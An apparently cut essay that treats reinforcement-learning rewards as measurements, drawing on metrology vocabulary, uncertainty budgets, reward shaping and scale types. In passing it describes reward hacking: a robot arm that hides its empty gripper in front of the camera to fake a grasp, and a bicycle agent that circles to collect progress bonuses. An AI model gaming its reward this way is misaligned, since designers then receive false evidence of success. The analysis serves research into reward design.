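# Reward functions as measurements: what is meant to be rewarded, what the sensor reports, and whether uncertainty budgets can describe the gap

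## The terms of measurement and the terms of reward

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a program assigns a number (the reward) to what it did, and training makes actions with high rewards more likely. Suppose a robot arm receives a reward whenever a camera image shows its gripper closed around an object. The arm can learn to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that the image appears to show a grasp even though the gripper is empty.

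This is both a badly chosen reward and a bad measurement. Someone wanted to know whether the gripper held the object, chose an instrument to find out, and accepted its output without question. People who train machines often use "reward" for what the designer wants, for the formula, and for the number that comes out. Metrology, the science of measurement, has separate words for these.

The standard source for those terms is OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), usually called VIM after its French title. OIML, the International Organization of Legal Metrology, is an intergovernmental body that harmonises the rules for measuring instruments. It is one of eight organisations in the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which writes the vocabulary. The committee assumes that measurement rests on the same principles in physics, chemistry, medicine and engineering. It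 did not write the vocabulary with rewards in mind, so applying the terms to rewards is an analogy, and some terms fit better than others.

### The metrologist's words

The measurand is the "quantity intended to be measured", such as the length of a rod at 20 °C, and not the rod itself. OIML asks that its specification describe the kind of quantity and the state of the thing that carries it. For a reward, the measurand is whatever the designer wants more of. By OIML's standard, "a good grasp" is a poor specification. "The object stays clear of the table for two seconds after the arm lifts" comes closer but is still somewhat vague, and metrologists treat that vagueness as an uncertainty in its own right.

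A measurement procedure is a detailed description of how to carry out a measurement, including the model it relies on and any calculation needed to get the result. The measuring system is the physical equipment, which consists of one or more instruments and any other devices and supplies they need.

The sensor is the part of a measuring system that the phenomenon or body being measured affects directly. OIML's examples include the float of a level gauge, the photocell of a spectrometer and the sensing coil of a platinum thermometer. The indication is the value the instrument provides, such as a pointer position or a printed number. It can be a different kind of quantity from the one being measured. The platinum coil's electrical resistance changes with temperature, so the raw output may be in ohms although the user wants degrees.

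A measurement result is the set of values attributed to the measurand, together with any other relevant information. It is usually given as a single value with a stated uncertainty, though the uncertainty may be left out if it is considered negligible for the purpose at hand. In older usage, "result" could mean a raw indication, an uncorrected value or a corrected value, depending on context. The third edition of the vocabulary ended this usage.

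In the simplest training set-ups, a score goes straight from the classifier or grader to the training algorithm, with no correction and no uncertainty attached. In metrological terms, the designer has treated an indication as a finished result. That may be fine in a given case, but it amounts to claiming that the uncertainty is negligible, and somebody should have checked that claim.

### From the quantity measured to the quantity intended

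The word "intended" in the definition of the measurand is fairly recent. The second edition of the vocabulary, from 1993, defined the measurand as a "particular quantity subject to measurement". On that wording, the measurand is whatever the instrument responds to. A technician could still misread the instrument, but it is hard to see how they could measure the wrong quantity.

The third edition, first released in 2008, replaced this with the quantity intended. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand*, an online version of the entry with a comment from 2014, explains that the quantity someone measures may not be the one they meant to measure. When the definition separates the two, analysts can often put a correction into the measurement model (the equation that relates all the quantities involved) and calculate the intended value from the measured one. In *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*,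 De Bièvre, a member of the working group behind the edition, lists the analyst's "intention" among its main novelties. De Bièvre says the change requires analysts to think clearly about what they are going to measure and to announce it at the start of any publication. The equivalent for a reward designer would be to write down, before training starts, what the reward ought to track.

OIML gives two examples of the gap. In one, a voltmeter lowers the voltage it reads. A voltmeter draws some current from the battery, and if it draws enough, part of the battery's voltage drops across the battery's own internal resistance. OIML supplies no figures, but take a battery of 1.5 volts with an internal resistance of 50 ohms, and a poor voltmeter with a resistance of 950 ohms. The meter reads

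1.5 × 950 / (950 + 50) = 1.425 volts.

The meter correctly reads the voltage between the terminals, which is 1.425 volts while the meter is connected. But the measurand is the open-circuit voltage, the battery's voltage with nothing attached. Anyone who knows both resistances can calculate it: 1.425 × 1000 / 950 = 1.5 volts.

The other example is a steel rod. The measurand is the rod's length at 20 °C, but the room is at 23 °C and so is the rod. Steel lengthens by roughly 12 millionths per degree, so a one-metre rod is about 36 micrometres too long. With L for length, T for the rod's actual temperature and α for the expansion coefficient, the correction is

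L(20 °C) = L(T) / (1 + α(T − 20 °C)).

On the right-hand side, someone has to measure or look up the actual temperature, the length at that temperature, and the coefficient. OIML calls these three input quantities. Here the conditions of the measurement moved the measured quantity away from the intended one, and the instrument did not affect the rod.

In both examples, the gap can be corrected because physics supplies an equation. The robot's camera is a harder case. If a real grasp and a gripper hovering in front of the object produce the same image, no calculation on that image can tell them apart. The designer needs another sensor or another camera angle. The third edition's definition therefore allows for a gap between what is meant to be measured and what the instrument measures, but it does not guarantee that a correction exists.

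### Two temperatures

Temperature can enter the rod example in two places, and OIML treats them differently. In a direct measurement, an influence quantity is one that does not affect the quantity actually measured but does affect the relation between the indication and the result. OIML's example is the temperature of the micrometer, the screw gauge used to measure the rod. A warm micrometer has expanded, so its reading shifts even though the rod's length has not changed.

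The rod's own temperature is explicitly not an influence quantity in this sense. It changes the rod's real length, and it can enter into the definition of the measurand, as it does here in the words "at 20 °C". The rod's actual temperature of 23 °C is, strictly, an input quantity needed for the correction. Roughly, a quantity is an influence quantity if varying it would change the reading but not the thing being measured. Another of OIML's examples is bilirubin, a yellow pigment in blood, which can disturb a measurement of haemoglobin without altering how much haemoglobin there is.

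Usage varies. The vocabulary's companion, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), keeps the second edition's wider sense, which also covers quantities that affect the thing measured, such as the rod's temperature. The narrow sense seems more useful for rewards because it separates a change in the grasp from a change in the picture of the grasp. Oil on the object makes the grasp itself worse, so it is comparable to the rod's temperature, while glare on the lens changes only the picture and is comparable to the micrometer's temperature.

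The gripper's position in the line of sight is an influence quantity by the test, because hovering there changes the image without putting the object in the gripper's hold. It is an unusual one because the robot controls it, whereas a steel rod cannot warm the micrometer and has no training process that favours a long reading.

These terms look stable for now. ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), the draft of a fourth edition, was open for voting from 21 April to 14 July 2026. It keeps entries for measurand, sensor, indication and influence quantity and, according to its introduction, the existing definition of measurement. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the minutes of a January session, the committee would consider only editorial comments on the draft and hold substantive ones for a later edition. The minutes also report on a workshop about artificial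 intelligence that the committee's uncertainty group held in November 2025. One conclusion was that metrologists and AI researchers need a terminology that both recognise, which suggests they do not yet have one.

### The words of reinforcement learning

A policy is the rule by which the system under training chooses what to do in a given situation. In current practice it is mostly a neural network, which turns camera images into motor commands or a prompt into text. The reward function assigns a number to what the policy did. The return is the total reward over a whole attempt, often with later rewards counting for less:

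G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a discount factor, usually between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average return.

The proxy reward is the number that a program computes during training. It stands in for the designer's intended objective, which a program usually cannot compute. For a robot, the proxy may come from a camera and a few lines of code. For a language model, it tends to come from a reward model, a judge model or a verifier. A reward model is trained to score outputs, usually on people's preferences between them. A judge model is a language model prompted to grade outputs. A verifier is a program or model that passes or fails an output. A common kind of verifier is a set of unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code gives the right answers on chosen inputs.

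Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without achieving what the designer intended, as the arm does when it hovers in front of the object.

Some words, such as "model", mean different things in the two fields. A measurement model is an equation, like the one for the rod, whereas a reward model is more like an instrument that takes an input and returns a number, which may be wrong. "Verifier" fits the measurement vocabulary fairly well. OIML defines verification as the "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements", which is a decent description of what unit tests do. It reserves "validation" for cases where the requirements are also adequate for the intended use, and warns that not every verification is a validation. Code that passes weak tests has met the specified requirements, but rerunning those tests can't show whether the requirements were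 the right ones.

OIML accepts ordinal quantities, which people can put in order but cannot meaningfully subtract or divide. One of its examples is a patient's abdominal pain on a scale from zero to five, and a rater's score for a chatbot's answer looks much the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that on scales of agreement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7. Yet returns and average returns are calculated by adding rewards, which makes sense only if the steps are equal. The entry also reports little consensus among philosophers on how to define measurement, so this imperfect fit does not by itself disqualify rewards as measurements.

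In the pairing below, "loose" marks the places where a metrologist would have grounds to object.

| Metrology | Reward | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Measurand | What the designer wants more of | Loose: often a phrase such as "helpful", with no specified quantity or state |
| Measurement procedure | The reward function as a written method: code, grading instructions, the formula that combines scores | Close |
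| Measuring system | Everything that produces the score, such as cameras and software, or raters and their interface | Close for robots, loose for human raters |
| Sensor | A camera or touch sensor; for language models, the rater, judge model or test suite | Loose for language models: a rater or judge also interprets, which is partly the procedure's job |
| Indication | The raw score, rating or pass/fail output | Close, though ratings may be only ordinal |
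| Influence quantity | Whatever shifts the score but leaves the intended quality alone, such as glare on a lens | Loose: the policy may control it |
| Measurement result | The proxy reward that training uses | Loose: usually a bare number with no stated uncertainty |
| No counterpart | Policy, return | Metrology has no term for a measured object that training alters to raise its own reading |
| No counterpart | Reward hacking | The nearest idea is an uncorrected influence quantity, which lacks the element of optimisation |

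## How an uncertainty budget is built

When a calibration laboratory reports the length of a rod, it also reports an uncertainty, which a proxy reward usually lacks. The laboratory itemises the sources of that uncertainty in an uncertainty budget, which the JCGM vocabulary defines as a statement of a measurement uncertainty, its components, and their calculation and combination.

The method for building an uncertainty budget comes from the GUM. Its main text is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a lightly corrected version of a 1995 guide. The guide exists because laboratories had no common way of stating uncertainty, a problem that the International Committee for Weights and Measures, the field's highest authority, recognised in 1977. Of the 32 national laboratories sent a questionnaire, 21 replied. Almost all wanted a standard procedure, but they disagreed on which one.

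JCGM calls for a realistic estimate of uncertainty, partly because an exaggerated one can lead a factory, for example, to scrap good products or buy finer instruments than it needs. Many older methods aimed for a "safe" estimate, which in practice often meant a deliberately large one. JCGM also expresses every component as a standard deviation, whatever its origin, whereas the older methods sorted errors into random and systematic, with separate rules for combining each.

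In JCGM's definition, uncertainty describes the spread of values that someone could reasonably attribute to the measurand. Error is how far the result is from the measurand's value, and it cannot be known exactly. A result with a large uncertainty may still be almost perfectly right, but the worry with rewards is a result that has a tiny uncertainty and is badly wrong.

### From the measurand to a model

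The analyst starts by specifying the measurand in enough detail for the required accuracy. To measure a one-metre steel bar to the nearest micrometre, the analyst has to state the temperature and air pressure at which the length is defined, and perhaps how the bar is supported. These details don't matter if the bar is measured only to the nearest millimetre. Metrologists call the uncertainty from any remaining vagueness in the specification "definitional uncertainty".

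Next comes the measurement model,

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N),

where Y is the measurand and the Xs are the input quantities. The rod's correction formula has this form, but the function need not be so tidy. JCGM allows one that exists only as a computer program, or one that somebody found by experiment. But it has to contain every quantity, corrections included, that contributes significantly to the uncertainty.

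OIML's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2020), the part of the GUM that deals with models, recommends building f in stages. The analyst writes down a basic model from the physics, looks for effects that arise in the actual measurement and adds terms for them, then checks whether the model is adequate. This may take several passes.

JCGM lists possible sources of uncertainty, including samples that don't represent the measurand, poorly known environmental conditions, personal bias in reading a dial, limited resolution, and approximations built into the procedure. Several of these apply readily to rewards. A set of prompts can be an unrepresentative sample, and a rater has personal biases.

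If a known effect pushes the result in one direction, the analyst calculates and applies a correction. JCGM then assumes that the remaining error from that effect averages zero. The correction is never perfectly known, so its uncertainty goes into the budget. JCGM says to avoid leaving the result uncorrected and enlarging the stated uncertainty to cover the effect, except in very special circumstances.

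### Putting a number on each input

Every input needs an estimate and a standard uncertainty, and there are two ways to get the latter.

A Type A evaluation estimates uncertainty statistically from repeated observations. For n independent readings with standard deviation s, the best estimate is the mean, and its standard uncertainty is s/√n. In JCGM's illustration, 20 temperature readings have a mean of 100.14 °C and a standard deviation of 1.49 °C, so the standard uncertainty of the mean is 1.49/√20 = 0.33 °C.

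A Type B evaluation uses any other source of information, such as calibration certificates, handbooks, manufacturers' specifications or general experience. The analyst must convert whatever the source provides into a standard deviation. For example, if a certificate gives the mass of a weight with an uncertainty of 240 micrograms "at the three standard deviation level", the analyst divides by three to get 80 micrograms.

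Often the source gives only limits. In JCGM's example, a handbook gives the expansion coefficient of copper as 16.52 × 10⁻⁶ per °C, with an error that should not exceed 0.40 × 10⁻⁶. Without other information, the analyst treats every value between the limits as equally likely. The standard deviation is then the half-width of the range divided by √3, here 0.23 × 10⁻⁶. If values near the limits seem less likely than those in the middle, a triangular distribution may be more realistic, and the divisor becomes √6.

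JCGM defends Type B evaluations, which can look like guesswork, by pointing out that a standard deviation calculated from a few readings is also unreliable. That standard deviation is itself uncertain by about 24% with 10 readings and by 10% with 50, so a well-informed judgement can easily be more reliable.

JCGM treats probability as a degree of belief, so a distribution can describe what someone knows about a fixed quantity. An analyst who suspects a constant offset can therefore give it a distribution and include it in the budget, even though the offset causes no scatter in repeated readings.

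Types A and B describe how a component of uncertainty was evaluated, not whether it is random or systematic. The same component can be random in one use and systematic in another. Scatter in the calibration of a reference weight, for example, is random for the laboratory that calibrates it, but leaves a fixed offset for everyone who later uses the certificate.

### Combining the components

Some inputs affect the result more than others, and the sensitivity coefficient cᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ gives the change in the result per unit change in input i. When nobody can differentiate f, an experimenter can estimate cᵢ by varying input i, holding the others constant and measuring the change in the result.

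JCGM calls the formula that combines everything the law of propagation of uncertainty:

u²(y) = Σ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢcⱼ u(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here u(y) is the combined standard uncertainty of the result y, and u(xᵢ) is the standard uncertainty of input i. The first sum runs over all the inputs. The second runs over each pair of different inputs and uses their covariance u(xᵢ, xⱼ), which measures how much the errors in the two estimates tend to vary together. The second sum is zero if the inputs are independent.

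An uncertainty budget has to account for correlation between errors, which people are tempted to assume is zero. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors wired in series, all calibrated against the same standard resistor, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. If the ten errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the total uncertainty would be 0.1 × √10 = 0.32 ohm. But an error in the standard shifts all ten resistors in the same direction, so the total uncertainty is 1 ohm, the same relative uncertainty as for a single resistor. Similarly, averaging ten graders would presumably not reduce a bias they share.

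Some users want an interval instead of a standard deviation. They multiply by a coverage factor k to get the expanded uncertainty,

U = k · u(y).

If the result is roughly normally distributed and the uncertainty estimate is based on enough data, k = 2 gives an interval with about 95% confidence, and k = 3 about 99%. JCGM points out that multiplying the combined standard uncertainty by k adds no information. Deciding whether an item passes, given such an interval, is a separate step that uses acceptance limits.

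According to JCGM's note in the vocabulary, the written budget should include:

- the measurement model
- the estimates and uncertainties of the quantities in it
- covariances
- the type of probability distribution used for each quantity
- degrees of freedom (roughly, how much independent information stands behind an uncertainty)
- the type of evaluation, A or B
- any coverage factor.

The purpose is to let somebody else redo the calculation when better information turns up.

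### A budget for a steel rod

The rod at 23 °C makes a convenient example. All the figures here are illustrative. The measurand is still the length at 20 °C, the expansion coefficient α is now 11.5 × 10⁻⁶ per K, and the mean reading is 1,000.0500 mm. For an expansion this small, a simple subtraction agrees with the exact formula to about a nanometre:

L(20 °C) ≈ L − Lα(T − 20 °C).

The correction is 1 m × 11.5 × 10⁻⁶ per K × 3 K = 34.5 µm, which lowers the estimate to 1,000.0155 mm. The components of uncertainty are as follows.

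| Source | Standard uncertainty | Evaluation | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rod temperature | 0.1 K | Type B, thermometer certificate | Lα = 11.5 µm per K | 1.15 µm |
| Expansion coefficient | 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ per K | Type B, handbook | L(T − 20 °C) = 3 m·K | 1.5 µm |
| Repeatability | 0.8 µm | Type A, four readings | 1 | 0.8 µm |
| Instrument calibration | 0.5 µm | Type B, calibration certificate | 1 | 0.5 µm |

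Assuming that the inputs are independent, the combined standard uncertainty is

√(1.15² + 1.5² + 0.8² + 0.5²) = √4.46 ≈ 2.1 µm,

and with k = 2 the expanded uncertainty is 4.2 µm. The laboratory would report (1,000.0155 ± 0.0042) mm and state the value of k. The independence is itself an assumption. If the laboratory had determined the expansion coefficient with the same thermometer that it used on the rod, the first two rows would be correlated and the sum would need a covariance term.

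A budget like this helps show what to improve. Taking 100 readings instead of four would cut the repeatability from 0.8 to 0.16 µm, but the combined figure would only fall from 2.1 to 2.0 µm. Cooling the rod to 20 °C would help more, because the sensitivity to the expansion coefficient would drop to zero and the total to about 1.5 µm. The temperature row would remain because, as OIML notes, a thermometer that reads exactly 20 °C gives a correction of zero with a nonzero uncertainty.

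If the technician forgets the correction and reports (1,000.0500 ± 0.0042) mm, the error is 34.5 µm, about 16 times the combined standard uncertainty. Nobody could detect this error from the uncertainty figures, and more readings would not help, because each is too long by the same amount.

If the technician never thought of temperature at all, the first two rows would be missing, and the combined uncertainty would be √(0.8² + 0.5²) = 0.94 µm. The wrong result would then look more than twice as precise as the right one. OIML warns that leaving out a contribution can make the uncertainty unrealistically small, and can even make the value itself wrong.

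A careful design can remove some components of uncertainty before anyone has to estimate them. In one of JCGM's worked examples, a laboratory compares a 50 mm end gauge (a block that serves as a length standard) with a known gauge of the same nominal length. Both gauges expand by nearly the same amount, so the 0.41 °C uncertainty in the test bed's temperature cancels out to a first approximation.

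Any difference in temperature between the two gauges does not cancel. The laboratory believes this difference is within 0.05 °C either way, which contributes 16.6 nanometres to a combined uncertainty of 32 nanometres. JCGM adds that this belief is reliable only to 50%. The largest component, 25 nanometres, comes from the certificate of the known gauge. ISO's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2026), a part of the GUM devoted to examples and published in July 2026, covers more cases.

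### When the straight-line approximation fails

The propagation formula approximates f as a straight line near the estimates. This is fine for the rod but can fail badly elsewhere. JCGM describes measuring the height of a column of liquid with a device whose axis may lean slightly. A lean in either direction makes the measured distance too long, so the errors never cancel. The sensitivity coefficient is zero when the axis is upright, so the lean would add nothing to the uncertainty calculated with the formula. Yet if the lean has a standard deviation of 0.01 radians (about half a degree) in one plane, the reading for a one-metre column is too long by 50 µm on average.

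The usual remedy is Monte Carlo propagation. A computer draws a value for each input from its probability distribution, runs the model, and repeats this many times. The spread of the outputs gives the uncertainty without derivatives. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), the current introduction to the GUM, treats this method as the reference standard for checking the simpler formula. The formula is acceptable if the two results agree closely enough.

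This would matter for rewards that pass or fail an output. Such a score jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and useless as a sensitivity coefficient. Monte Carlo can handle the jump, but it can't supply an input that is missing from the model. It would return the same 0.94 µm for the forgetful technician's model.

### What a budget takes for granted

JCGM acknowledges that an unrecognised systematic effect contributes to the error of a result but cannot be included in the uncertainty. In an annex, it writes that small evaluated uncertainties therefore do not guarantee a small error. They only describe how near the result is likely to be to the best value that present knowledge supports.

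This happens in very good laboratories too. OIML gives the example of comparing a stainless-steel weight with a platinum-iridium standard, using a device that compares the force of gravity on each. Steel is less dense, so the steel weight is bigger and its centre of gravity can sit higher, where gravity is very slightly weaker. An analyst who ignores this difference in gravity makes an error of about 3 micrograms, which is as large as the standard uncertainty of the whole comparison. For one-kilogram weights, a height difference of little more than a centimetre is enough to cause that error.

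The method can handle an effect once somebody suspects it, if only through a rough Type B estimate, but it has difficulty with effects that nobody has thought of. JCGM advises measuring the same thing by a different method or in a different laboratory, and revising the model when the results disagree. It also suggests check standards, which are objects that a laboratory remeasures regularly to see whether its system has changed. All of these checks rely on information from outside the original measurement, which the budget alone doesn't provide.

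The quality of a budget depends on the people who write it. JCGM says its framework "cannot substitute for critical thinking, intellectual honesty and professional skill", and the 2023 introduction repeats that evaluating uncertainty is neither routine nor purely mathematical. The stated uncertainty also doesn't cover blunders, such as a miscopied reading.

A budget also assumes that its distributions still hold when the instrument is used. OIML says to use a model only within the ranges for which it was developed and checked. Its example is a spring balance, which works because the spring's extension is proportional to the load, but only for small extensions. Conditions can also drift within the range. To check for this, JCGM suggests comparing the average of the first half of a series of readings with that of the second half. For a steel rod, there would ideally be no difference. The assumption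 is harder to meet for a reward, because training changes the policy and therefore the outputs that the reward has to score.

Finally, the GUM mainly covers well-defined physical quantities, which JCGM describes as having an "essentially unique value". Its example of a measurand that falls short is the thickness of a sheet of material. If the specification omits where on the sheet to measure, different places give different thicknesses, and each is a correct answer. The analyst can estimate the resulting uncertainty by measuring in several places, but reducing it requires a fuller definition of the measurand, because a better micrometer won't help.

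## Whether a reward is a measurement, and of what

An uncertainty budget needs a measurand, and it is not obvious that a reward has one. The argument that rewards are measurements goes like this:

- A designer intends some quantity, such as how well a car drives.
- The reward procedure attributes values to that quantity.
- Any difference between those values and the quantity is therefore measurement error.

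The second edition of the international vocabulary of metrology (VIM) defined error as the result minus a true value of the measurand. The third edition subtracts a reference value instead, as the International Measurement Confederation's *Overview and rationale of VIM3* explains. A laboratory can produce a reference value, unlike a true value. So a designer can calculate a reward's error only after obtaining a value more trustworthy than the reward, for example by checking by hand whether the gripper holds the object.

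### What a reward is for

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, write that the reward signal defines the goal. On this account, a reward cannot be inaccurate, because there is no separate goal for it to measure. The learning problem consists of an environment and a reward, and a policy is good to the extent that it collects the reward. This works well for chess, where a program can recognise checkmate and everyone agrees that checkmate is the goal.

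But Sutton and Barto also advise designers to reward what they really want. They warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take pieces and lose the game. The warning only makes sense if the designer has a goal apart from the reward. The reward defines the goal of the mathematical problem, which may or may not match the designer's goal.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about that separate goal. They assume that designers choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. Bayes' rule then gives

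P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M) P(w),

where w is the reward the designer really wants, w̃ is the one the designer wrote down, and M is the training environment.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot whose designer thought about grass and dirt but not about lava. Suppose, for illustration, that crossing lava is worth −10, 0 or +10 points, each equally likely beforehand. Training includes no lava, so the written reward fits all three values equally well. Each keeps its probability of one third, and the average is zero. A robot that maximises average reward would therefore cross the lava if that saved two points' worth of travel, but one that guards against the worst case would go around. The researchers use a risk-averse planner for this reason.

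This account is the closest to metrology. The written reward is an indication, the assumption about designers is a measurement model, and the result is a distribution with a spread. As in any measurement, the model may be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine this problem for methods that infer a reward from someone's behaviour. Most such methods assume that people act almost optimally, apart from some noise. But people tend to be especially impatient about short delays, and many are not neutral about risk. Skalse and Abate expect any model of human behaviour to contain errors of this kind, so they ask how much a given error distorts the inferred reward.

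Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes a different assumption, that a well-trained system will aim at reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. The essay concerns model-free policy gradient algorithms. In the simplest of these, the update after an action is

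change in parameters = learning rate × return × ∇ log π(action | situation),

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the action. The return is just a multiplier. It makes the action more or less likely in future, and the policy doesn't need to represent it in any way.

Even if that is all a reward does, it still makes sense to ask whether it is accurate. A farmer might weigh each cow's milk and breed from the cows that give the most. The cows are not trying to raise the reading, but the weighing is still a measurement, and a faulty scale would lead the farmer to breed from the wrong cows. Both arguments can be right, because Turner's is about what a trained policy aims for and the measurement argument is about what the designer uses the number for.

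Some people also think Turner's claim covers too few algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted online, cites the pseudonymous writer gwern, who argues that a broad range of algorithms do optimise reward. A program that searches for the moves with the highest predicted reward is a plausible example, and an error in its reward can directly affect every move. *Two notions of a goal* adds that an agent whose training has ended only chooses actions, whereas a continual learner, such as a human, keeps learning while it acts. Reward errors would presumably keep shaping a continual learner as long as it is in use. Whether language models come to pursue their grader's approval is an empirical question.

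But Turner's account exposes a gap in the argument. Designers include some rewards only to help a system learn, and those rewards don't attribute a value to anything.

### Rewards that differ and teach the same thing

A robot that earns nothing until it finishes a task may never stumble on success. Designers therefore often add bonuses for progress, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

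F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. When the bonuses are summed over a whole attempt, every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. If the finished state has a potential of zero, the return changes by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy that starts there gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy is still the best.

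Suppose an arm starts far from a block. It can move near the block and then grasp it carefully, or it can snatch at it from where it is. Let γ be 1, and let the potentials be 2 for "far", 7 for "near" and 0 for "finished".

| Move | Original reward | Bonus | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: far to near | −1 | 7 − 2 = 5 | 4 |
| Careful: near to finished | 10 | 0 − 7 = −7 | 3 |
| Snatch: far to finished | 6 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 4 |

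The careful method's total falls from 9 to 7 and the snatch's from 6 to 4. Every reward has changed, one of them by 7 points, but the careful method still scores 3 points more.

The arm could exploit a plain bonus of 5 points for getting near the block. If each move loses a point, it could back away and approach again, gaining 3 points per round trip, for ever. Under the potential-based scheme, backing away gives a bonus of −5, so the bonuses cancel and each round trip loses 2 points. Ng and colleagues mention a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles because its designers rewarded progress towards a goal without penalising movement away from it. They also proved that any bonus not of the potential-based form will change which policy is best in some environment.

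The new rewards in the table differ from the original ones by up to 7 points, but none of these errors matter because they cancel, much as the temperature of the test bed does in JCGM's comparison of two end gauges. Training depends on the difference between the returns of different policies. An uncertainty budget for a reward should probably describe the uncertainty of that difference, since large errors at individual steps may cancel and small ones may add up over a long attempt.

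Errors that look uniform don't always cancel. If a faulty program subtracts 4 points from every original reward in the table, the careful method loses 8 points over two steps and falls from 9 to 1. The snatch takes only one step, so it falls from 6 to 2 and now wins.

The theorem is about the best policy, which training may never reach. Two rewards with the same best policy can lead to different results after a fixed amount of training, which is why designers use shaping.

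The same ambiguity limits what an observer can learn from behaviour. As Skalse and Abate point out, someone who observes only an optimal policy cannot distinguish between two rewards that share it. Either reward may be enough to imitate the behaviour, but finding out what a person wants requires identifying the right one.

### How much the numbers mean

Even if a reward attributes values to something, those values may carry less information than the arithmetic of training requires. In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens published a classification of scales that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts them by how freely someone can change the numbers without losing information.

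| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | Physical example | Possible reward example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | Mohs hardness of minerals | A rater's ranking of answers |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | Scores learned from preferences, if the model behind them holds |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Length in metres | Trip time in seconds |
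| Absolute | None | A count of objects | Number of unit tests passed |

Averaging ordinal scores is risky. Suppose a grader rates answers from 1 to 4. One chatbot gets two 3s and another gets a 1 and a 4, so the first leads by 3 to 2.5 on average. Relabelling the top grade as 10 keeps the grades in the same order, but now the second chatbot leads by 5.5 to 3. If the grades are truly ordinal, both labellings are equally good and the data don't determine which chatbot is better on average, but reinforcement learning would still favour one of them.

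Another of OIML's ordinal quantities is Rockwell C hardness, which a tester finds by pressing a diamond cone into metal under a fixed load. Each point on the scale corresponds to 2 micrometres of depth, but equal steps in depth need not be equal steps in hardness. A count of passed unit tests has the same problem. The count is exact, but if the user needs the whole program to work, going from eight passes out of ten to nine may be worth much less than going from nine to ten.

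Metrologists accept ordinal quantities, but it is less clear whether their vocabulary covers ratings of helpfulness. Ehrlich, who convenes the JCGM group responsible for the vocabulary, says the first draft of the fourth edition still focused on physical, chemical and biological properties and left out psychosocial ones.

Stevens defined measurement more loosely, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and every reward function does this. In a foreword to *Measurement Across the Sciences* by Mari, Wilson and Maul (2023), the educational-measurement specialist Robert Mislevy warns against using a weak definition to justify calling numbers measurements and then a stronger one, often tacitly, to interpret them. Someone makes this mistake if they call a judge's scores measurements because a rule produced them, then average them as though the steps between scores were equal.

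Scores learned from human preferences are an in-between case. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, list what different kinds of feedback reveal about an unknown reward. A bare statement that one attempt is no better than another gives an inequality between their returns, which is ordinal information. The probability q that people prefer the first attempt says more under the Bradley-Terry model, which is commonly used to train reward models:

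q = e^G₁ / (e^G₁ + e^G₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns. Only the difference between them matters. Scores of 1.1 and 0 predict that people will choose the first answer about three times in four, and so do scores of 101.1 and 100.

For a chatbot, people usually compare answers to the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant can differ from prompt to prompt. This doesn't harm training that only has to choose among answers to each prompt. But if an answer to one prompt scores 5 and an answer to another scores 3, the first answer isn't necessarily better, unless other data put scores for the two prompts on a common scale.

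The model sets the size of each score difference by how consistently people choose. If 99% of raters prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, the scores differ by ln(99/1) = 4.6. If only 60% prefer a medical answer with a safe dose to one with a dangerous dose, because the rest don't notice, the scores differ by ln(60/40) = 0.41. Training on these scores would penalize the typo about eleven times as much as the dangerous dose.

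Researchers can at least test whether the steps are consistent. If people prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, the model predicts that they prefer A to C by 6 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a parallel argument in psychology, where Joel Michell objected that designers of psychological tests assume that attributes such as ability are quantities and make no serious attempt to check. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied that the statistical models behind the tests make predictions, and that successful predictions are indirect evidence that the attributes are quantities. A reward model's successful predictions would similarly be evidence of equal steps in whatever drives people's choices, but the model in the overdose example would pass the test and still be wrong about what matters.

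### When a quantity has several true values

The other premise is that the designer intends to reward some quantity. "Drives well" and "helpful" name something, but perhaps not a single quantity with one value.

In the vocabulary's third edition, a true value is any value consistent with the definition of the quantity. A vague definition therefore allows several true values, as with the thickness of a sheet of material. OIML treats the resulting definitional uncertainty as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of the quantity. Kacker notes in *True value and uncertainty in measurement* that most measurands are specified by a description, which is necessarily incomplete because it mentions only the significant influences.

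Consider three cars with perfect sensors:

- Car A takes 20 minutes and brakes hard three times.
- Car B takes 24 minutes and never brakes hard.
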